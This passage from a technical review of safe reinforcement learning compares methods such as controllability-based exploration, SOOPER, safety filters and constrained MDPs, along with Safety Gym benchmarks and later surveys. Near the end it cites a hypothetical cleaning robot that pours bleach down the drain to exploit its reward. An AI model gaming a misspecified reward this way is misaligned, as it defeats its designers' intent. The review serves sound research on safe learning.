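*Risk-directed exploration* does without a teacher and relies on a learned measure of risk, which the agent keeps separate from its Q-values. In a method that Gehring and Precup published in 2013, this measure is *controllability*, $C$:

$$C(s,a) \leftarrow C(s,a) - \alpha'\big(|\delta| + C(s,a)\big)$$

where $\delta$ is the temporal-difference error and $\alpha'$ is a step size. $C$ settles near minus the average size of the error, so it is strongly negative for actions with unpredictable results. The agent chooses the action with the highest $Q(s,a) + wC(s,a)$, where the weight $w$ sets how much it avoids unpredictability. Suppose $w = 1$. An action with a Q-value of 5 and an average error of 2 scores 3, and loses to one with a Q-value of 4.5 and an average error of 0.2, which scores 4.3.

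Because the Q-values are separate, a designer can later remove the caution without losing what the agent has learned about reward. Gehring and Precup applied the method successfully to the hovering task. However, unpredictability is only an indirect sign of danger. The update uses an absolute value, so it treats good surprises the same as bad ones, and if $C$ starts at zero, an action the agent has never tried looks perfectly controllable.

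García and Fernández's main objection, which they also made to Geibel and Wysotzki's method, is that the agent must learn the risk before it can avoid it. In their 2012 experiments, they adapted that method to the same four tasks. In hovering, the method's cautious versions crashed much less often only after about 3,000 flights. In the business simulation, the agent never went bankrupt often enough to learn the risk.

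The objection still applies to many newer methods. Lim, Jeong and Lee (2026), in *Safe-Support Q-Learning*, point out that even *safety critics*, networks trained to estimate the risk of an action, need examples of unsafe transitions. Their alternative learns Q-values from a policy that they assume stays within a safe set of states, and keeps the new policy close to that one. The method still depends on outside knowledge through this assumption, which they concede is easy to satisfy in some environments and hard in others.

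### Combining a fallback with a long-term estimate

A teacher can help from the first step, but most methods call on it only because of the current state, when it may already be too late. A learned estimate of risk can look further ahead, but it is useless at the start. García and Fernández therefore proposed combining them, and called this an open problem. The agent would ask for help in unfamiliar states and also whenever its estimate of long-term risk passed a threshold. (They suggest $C \ge w$ as one such test, but given how they define $C$, this would call the teacher in the most predictable situations. The inequality should point the other way.)

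Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, present an algorithm called SOOPER that carries out much of this proposal. It starts with a cautious *prior policy*, trained in a simulator or from existing data, and learns a model of the environment. Before each action, it checks whether

$$\sum_{\tau<t} \gamma^\tau c_\tau + \gamma^t\, Q_c(s_t,a_t) < d$$

The sum is the cost so far, and $d$ is the limit for the episode. $Q_c$ is a deliberately high estimate of the cost of taking the proposed action and then following the prior policy. If the total is below the limit, the agent takes the proposed action; otherwise, it follows the prior policy.

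SOOPER thus uses one estimate, $Q_c$, for both kinds of danger. It covers long-term risk because it includes all future cost. It also covers unfamiliar situations because the model consists of several neural networks, and any difference between their predictions adds to $Q_c$. Their predictions differ most where data is scarce, so the fallback can protect the agent starting in the first episode.

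The agent improves by practising in the learned model. A practice run ends when the rule would switch to the prior policy, and the agent receives a cautious estimate of the reward that the prior policy would have earned from that point. This teaches the agent to avoid the prior policy only where it can do better without it. A bonus for uncertain states and actions encourages the agent to gather useful data.

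Wendl and colleagues proved that, with high probability, SOOPER respects the cost limit in every episode of learning and its average shortfall from the best safe policy shrinks towards zero. As in most constrained MDPs, the limit applies only on average. The proof also assumes that the environment is smooth, with known bounds on how fast it can change, and that the model's margins of error contain the truth. The strongest assumption is that the prior policy can cope with any situation the learner gets into, meaning that its expected cost from every state is no higher than that of the best policy within the limit.

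They tested SOOPER on five simulated tasks, with a prior policy trained under different dynamics. It stayed within the limit throughout learning on all five, and matched or beat every other method that also did so. It also worked on a pole-balancing task with only camera images as input. In the hardware test, SOOPER chose actions 60 times a second for a remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres. Over five runs, it earned about twice the prior policy's reward while keeping the measured cost within the limit. The proof requires guaranteed margins of error, which neural networks do not provide, so these results are more encouraging than the proof alone. But each run was an episode with a fresh start, and learning without resets remains an open problem.

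### Filtering every action

A *safety filter* applies a stricter standard. It checks every action the agent proposes and replaces any that could lead to failure. Geramifard and colleagues' method, which García and Fernández class as teacher advice, already worked much like this. It used a model to check each action and called on a teacher if the action was unsafe. *Shielding* is a related technique that checks actions against a simplified model with a finite number of states, whereas filters work with the original states.

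*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that such interference need not make the final policy worse, although many researchers have assumed that it does. A *perfect* filter blocks every action that might take the agent outside the largest set of states from which it can stay safe forever, and allows all others. The agent can treat the filter as part of its environment and use any standard algorithm. Because the filter never changes the actions of a safe policy, the best policy with the filter gets as much reward as the best safe policy without it. This does not contradict Cohen and colleagues' theorem, because the filter supplies knowledge of the dangers in one particular environment, and the agent no longer has to be optimal in every environment.

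The theorem requires a perfect filter, an unchanging environment and episodes that all start in the safe set. Finding that set is the hard part. According to Oh and colleagues, exact methods cannot handle more than about six continuous state variables, but the agent in their test tasks received more than 40 measurements. They used a simulator to train neural networks to approximate the safe set and a fallback policy.

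They tested two filters on a simulated car that had to reach a goal or drive around a circle. One used the network's estimate of whether a state was safe. It allowed some violations, but fewer than Constrained Policy Optimization or an ordinary algorithm whose episodes ended at each violation. The other simulated the proposed action followed by the fallback policy, and allowed the action only if the car could still reach a known safe state. This filter prevented all violations in five training runs on either task. With both filters, the final return matched or exceeded that of the unfiltered methods, and on the circle task the simulation filter made learning much faster.

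The simulating filter could give this guarantee because a stopped car is safe. A helicopter in the air has no such simple option and would need a controller that can already hover or land.

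## Does the two-part division hold, and how has the field used it?

A safety filter is hard to place in García and Fernández's classification. It doesn't change the reward, so it belongs with the methods that change exploration, but it usually stays on after exploration has ended. In Oh and colleagues' theory, the filter is part of the environment, which neither half of the classification covers.

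### Where the halves overlap

García and Fernández saw several overlaps between the two halves. They concede that the exploration half strictly includes the other, because an agent that ranks policies differently will also explore differently. They therefore sort methods by whether the designer puts the risk in the quantity the agent maximises or only in how it picks actions while learning. This rule is workable because it depends on how a method was built rather than on its effects.

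Constrained methods are hard to place in the two-part division. García and Fernández admit that these methods could go in the exploration half, since an agent under a constraint still maximises the expected return. They put them in the criterion half because they consider that adding constraints changes the criterion enough to count as a transformation. This is more a decision than an argument, but it is sensible because a constraint also determines which final policies are acceptable.

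García and Fernández also concede that a small change can move a method from one half of their division to the other. Gehring and Precup add controllability, their measure of how predictable an action is, to the Q-value. If they had set a minimum for controllability instead, their method would be a constrained one. García and Fernández answer that this would be a different algorithm with different results. This is their best reply, because a large enough reward can outweigh a term added to the Q-value but can't override a constraint.

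Two methods are harder to tell apart under this division, though García and Fernández don't raise them as an objection. Geibel and Wysotzki's agent picks the action with the highest $\xi V - \rho$, and Gehring and Precup's picks the one with the highest $Q + wC$. Both combine a value estimate with a separately learned estimate of risk, yet the survey puts them in different categories. They differ only after training, when the designer can drop $C$ but Geibel and Wysotzki's policy keeps $\rho$. García and Fernández did suggest an experiment that would show how much this matters, which is to compare an agent that has $\rho$ in its objective with one that uses $\rho$ only to guide exploration.

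Taken literally, the definition's aim of maximising the expected return fits only the constrained criteria, one of the four groups. That aim makes more sense as a description of the designer's original task, which a method may then alter.

Later in the survey, García and Fernández also sort methods by whether the objective includes risk and whether the agent can detect immediate danger from its first steps, long-term danger once it has learned an estimate, or both. This yields five combinations, two of which they left as open problems: a risk-aware objective with immediate detection, and an ordinary objective with both kinds of detection. This is probably the more useful scheme for choosing a method, because it shows when protection begins.

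The two-part division is still useful if we apply it to each part of a method rather than to the whole method. SOOPER, for example, has a cost limit, which belongs to the criterion, and a fallback policy, which belongs to exploration. Classifying these parts separately shows both what protects the agent during learning and what remains in the finished policy.

### An outside test

Villalobos-Arias, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Modeling Risk in Reinforcement Learning*, tried the classification on later papers. They searched six databases for work published between January 2017 and August 2022 and found 418 papers. They kept 72 that tested a new or extended method in an experiment and in which safety affected the problem or its solution.

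The test was not fully independent. The team adjusted its search terms until they retrieved a control set of 11 works, made up of the survey and ten papers it cites. This favoured research that already resembled what García and Fernández call safe reinforcement learning.

Constrained criteria were the most common approach, used in 18 papers, a quarter of the sample. The table shows how many papers used each approach in each area of application. A paper with experiments in two areas counts twice, so the constrained row adds up to 22.

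| Approach | Toy problems | Engineering | Computer science | Economics | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Exponential | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Return minus weighted risk | 8 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Constrained | 10 | 10 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Other criteria | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Initial knowledge | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Demonstrations | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Learner asks for help | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
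| Teacher steps in | 4 | 5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Other teacher methods | 1 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Risk-directed exploration | 6 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The row for worst-case methods is empty. Villalobos-Arias and colleagues suggest that such methods are too restrictive for common applications. Their search terms probably contributed too, since they included "safe reinforcement learning" and "risk sensitive" but not "robust". Research on robust MDPs continued under its own name, so the row may be empty only because the two fields had stopped using the same terms. It is also surprising that a learner asks for help in only one paper, because García and Fernández had considered that approach, which includes their own PI-SRL, one of the most promising.

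Some placements show how hard the boundary is to apply. Villalobos-Arias and colleagues cite 2019 work by Cheng and colleagues, which uses a *control barrier function* to keep a learning agent's actions within safe limits, as their example of a constrained method. They cite a "safe exploration mask" for Q-learning as an example of a teacher stepping in. The two methods are in different halves of the division, although both steer the agent away from unsafe actions while it learns. García and Fernández had put Geramifard and colleagues' action checker, which is closely related to both methods, under teacher advice.

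The team also needed categories that the survey lacks. It counted 178 sources of risk in the 72 papers and recorded, among other things, who would be harmed and how badly. The main victim was the agent itself in 148 cases and a person or another agent in only 10. In 67 cases the danger existed only in an abstract test problem. A classification by technique doesn't show who would be harmed or whether the danger is real, since the same constraint can protect a simulated robot or a pedestrian.

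One of the team's distinctions does support the two-part division. Ninety of the risks, such as a hole in a fixed place, were avoidable once an agent knew enough. The other 88 also involved chance, such as a slippery floor beside the hole. Safer exploration is the natural remedy for the first group, but the optimization criterion has to account for dangers that remain after learning.

### How constraints became the standard

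AI safety researchers took up the survey early. In 2016 Amodei and several colleagues listed safe exploration as one of five practical research problems concerning accidents in machine learning. They called it arguably the most studied of the five and referred readers to García and Fernández's survey and one other for the literature. They outlined six routes to safe exploration: risk-sensitive criteria, demonstrations, simulators, exploration within known safe bounds, a trusted policy and human oversight. The first of these roughly corresponds to the entire first half of the survey.

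In 2019, Ray, Achiam and Amodei of OpenAI proposed in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that the field adopt constrained reinforcement learning as its main formalism. They argued that designers should specify safety separately from the task and that a limit on a cost is the natural way to do it, but they did not recommend a particular algorithm.

They mainly argue that a designer cannot check before training whether a penalty for danger is the right size, and that too large a penalty may stop the agent from learning anything. Even a penalty that yields a safe final policy doesn't ensure safety during training. They also point out that safety requirements tend to saturate, so that past some point, reducing the measured danger makes the system no safer in any useful sense. A limit captures this directly, while a weighted sum keeps rewarding further reductions.

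Ray and colleagues rejected measures of risk based on the return alone, including limits on its variance and minimum returns, because these mix up performance and safety. They also rejected the requirement that an agent always be able to get back to where it was, since this rules out good irreversible actions as well as bad ones.

These exclusions narrowed the term "constrained". Of the four entries listed as constrained in García and Fernández's table, only the tax-collection system still qualifies under Ray and colleagues' arguments. Geibel and Wysotzki's method, which García and Fernández had classed as risk-sensitive, fits the 2019 proposal well because it measures danger separately from reward and limits that danger.

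Ray and colleagues released Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks, to make methods comparable. A robot has to reach a goal, press a button or push a box while avoiding things such as hazardous areas, fragile vases and moving obstacles. The robot can be a simple point, a car or a four-legged machine. Eighteen environments have safety requirements, and another nine omit them so that researchers can test task performance alone. The layout changes at random in every episode, so an agent can't succeed by memorising a route.

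In their experiments, each step with any kind of unsafe interaction had a cost of 1, and a single limit applied to the total cost. The table gives averages over the 18 environments, with three training runs in each. Every figure is relative to PPO. PPO and TRPO are standard algorithms that ignore the costs.

| Method | Final return | Cost above the limit | Cost per step over all of training |
|---|---|---|---|
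| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| PPO with a Lagrange multiplier | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| TRPO with a Lagrange multiplier | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| Constrained Policy Optimization | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

The Lagrangian methods nearly met the limit but kept only a quarter to a third of the return. Constrained Policy Optimization kept much more of the return but often broke the limit. This surprised Ray and colleagues because the method is designed to enforce constraints at every update.

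The last column matters most for safe exploration. Even the Lagrangian agents incurred about a quarter of PPO's cost over the course of training, and they learned what was dangerous by doing it. García and Fernández's old objection therefore still applied. Ray and colleagues acknowledge that a constrained MDP does not by itself provide a way to explore safely, and they chose this measure so that damage during learning would count. They also note that averaging over a long run can hide a bad start. The measure also does not reflect how serious an accident was, because every kind of contact adds the same cost.

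Safety Gym also moved attention away from teachers. It supplies reward and cost signals but no teacher, and its baselines all learn from those signals alone, whereas much of the survey's second half was about knowledge an agent might have before it incurs any cost. The proposal doesn't forbid teachers, and a method that used one to keep costs down would score well.

### What later surveys sorted instead

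Villalobos-Arias and colleagues put the classification to work. Most later surveys describe it and then sort the field by something else.

In *Safe Learning and Optimization Techniques*, Kim, Allmendinger and López-Ibáñez (2021) extend the subject beyond reinforcement learning to any search in which trying a bad option can break equipment or hurt someone, such as a series of chemical experiments. They classify algorithms by aim and method, and by whether the problem is an MDP. Their formulation limits the number of failures allowed, often to zero. They also distinguish unsafe designs, which do damage when tested, from infeasible ones, which are merely useless.

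Many of the algorithms they review come from Bayesian optimisation and active learning, which choose each new test with the help of a statistical model. Such an algorithm often relies on a known bound $L$ on how quickly safety can change. It treats an untested option $x$ as safe if some option $x'$ already known to be safe satisfies

$$l(x') - L\,d(x',x) \ge h$$

where $l(x')$ is a cautious estimate of the safety score of $x'$, $d$ is the distance between the options, and $h$ is the lowest acceptable score. Suppose a tested setting scores at least 10, the minimum is 4, and the score can fall by at most 2 per unit of distance. Every setting within 3 units is then safe to try, and each result may extend the safe region further.

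PI-SRL also treats states near known ones as safe, but it has no such bound to justify this. With the rule in Kim and colleagues' survey, an agent can identify danger without encountering it, which García and Fernández thought impossible without outside knowledge. This is consistent with their claim, because the bound and the first safe setting must both come from outside knowledge.

In *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Gu, Yang and colleagues organise their review around five questions: how to find a safe policy, how much training data that takes, what applications exist, which benchmarks to use and what challenges remain. García and Fernández barely discussed the question about data, which matters because two methods may reach the same safe policy after very different amounts of exposure to danger. Gu and colleagues divide the methods mainly into model-based and model-free,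 and treat the constrained MDP as the usual model of the problem.

By 2024, work on García and Fernández's constrained criterion had grown enough to need its own classification. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) divides the criterion into seven formulations. These differ in whether the constraint applies to a whole episode or to every step, whether it must hold on average or with certainty, and whether it can change over time.

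Wachi and colleagues also show how some formulations relate mathematically. For example, a designer may want to limit the probability that the agent *ever* enters an unsafe state. This is hard to optimise directly, but the probability can never exceed the expected number of unsafe steps:

$$P(\text{at least one unsafe step}) \le E[\text{number of unsafe steps}]$$

Keeping the right-hand side below 0.05 therefore guarantees that at most 5% of runs go wrong, but it also makes the agent somewhat more cautious than necessary. If one run in 50 goes wrong and spends ten steps in danger, the probability of a run going wrong is 0.02, but the expected number of dangerous steps per run is 0.2, so the agent would have to reject a policy that meets the original requirement.

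Their theory leaves out limits on the variance of the return and the requirement that the agent be able to get back to safety, both of which García and Fernández had used as leading examples of constraints. The heading is still in use, but it no longer covers much of what the survey put under it.

The most recent of these surveys, by Kushwaha and colleagues (April 2026), calls constrained MDPs the "prevalent formalism". Its definition requires an agent to maximise performance while satisfying constraints during both training and deployment, which is only one of the nine combinations that García and Fernández's wording allowed. Most constrained algorithms do not meet this requirement, as their costs in Safety Gym show.

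Kushwaha and colleagues also add safety among several learning agents, the subject of three of their five open problems. If two drones must stay ten metres apart, neither can guarantee the distance alone, because it depends on what both do. García and Fernández's scheme includes a learner and sometimes a teacher who shares its goal, but no other learners whose constraints are linked to its own.

Kushwaha and colleagues change the 2015 classification when they retell it. They give Geibel and Wysotzki as the example of a constrained criterion, and they put CVaR under risk-sensitive criteria, although García and Fernández had discussed it among the other criteria. Geibel and Wysotzki's full title mentions both risk sensitivity and constraints, and each label fits part of the work. The problem is constrained because the designer sets a limit on risk, and the solution is risk-sensitive because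 the algorithm maximises a weighted sum. García and Fernández sorted by the formula the agent maximises, while researchers who now begin with a constrained MDP tend to look at the problem first.

This is good evidence that people still use the survey as a reference, but weaker evidence that it directed the field. Kim and colleagues define their scope partly by what the survey omits, and Wachi and colleagues take one of its headings as their subject. But the shift to constrained MDPs draws on other work. Ray and colleagues and the later surveys trace the formalism to a 1999 book by Eitan Altman. Ray and colleagues also appeal to engineering safety standards, and they recommend García and Fernández's survey chiefly for its historical perspective.

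### What the categories leave out

García and Fernández's classification assumes that the designer has specified the reward and the danger correctly. In their 2016 list, Amodei and colleagues describe a cleaning robot whose reward depends on how much bleach it uses. Such a robot might pour bleach down the drain, and cautious exploration would not help, because the reward encourages wasting bleach.

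Ray and colleagues discuss the objection that constraints only move this problem from the reward to the cost. They reply that people can teach a cost function by example, just as they can a reward function, and Safe RLHF later did this for language models. Ray and colleagues also conjecture that a learned cost would transfer better between tasks, since a rule against hitting people applies whatever a robot is building. That seems plausible for simple prohibitions but less convincing for harms that depend on context. A cost function can also omit a danger as easily as a reward function can.

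Formal verification has no clear place in the classification either. A designer can write a safety rule in a logical language that expresses the order of events, such as "do not open the valve until the pressure has fallen", and a program can then check whether a policy obeys it. Checking a policy after training changes neither the criterion nor the exploration. A shield can also enforce such rules, which brings them closer to Geramifard and colleagues' method. Wachi and colleagues also exclude these rules from their framework, because it covers only numerical constraints.

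*Offline* reinforcement learning, in which the learner uses a fixed set of recorded data, fits the division only partly. The nearest category is learning from demonstrations, but these come from a teacher performing the task, while a company's or hospital's records may contain poor decisions and leave out the situations that matter most. When Villalobos-Arias and colleagues classified a 2022 paper on safe offline learning, they put it under teacher advice, among the methods where the roles of teacher and learner are unclear. An offline learner doesn't explore during training, so if it misjudges an action that the records don't cover, the mistake will first show up when someone uses the policy.
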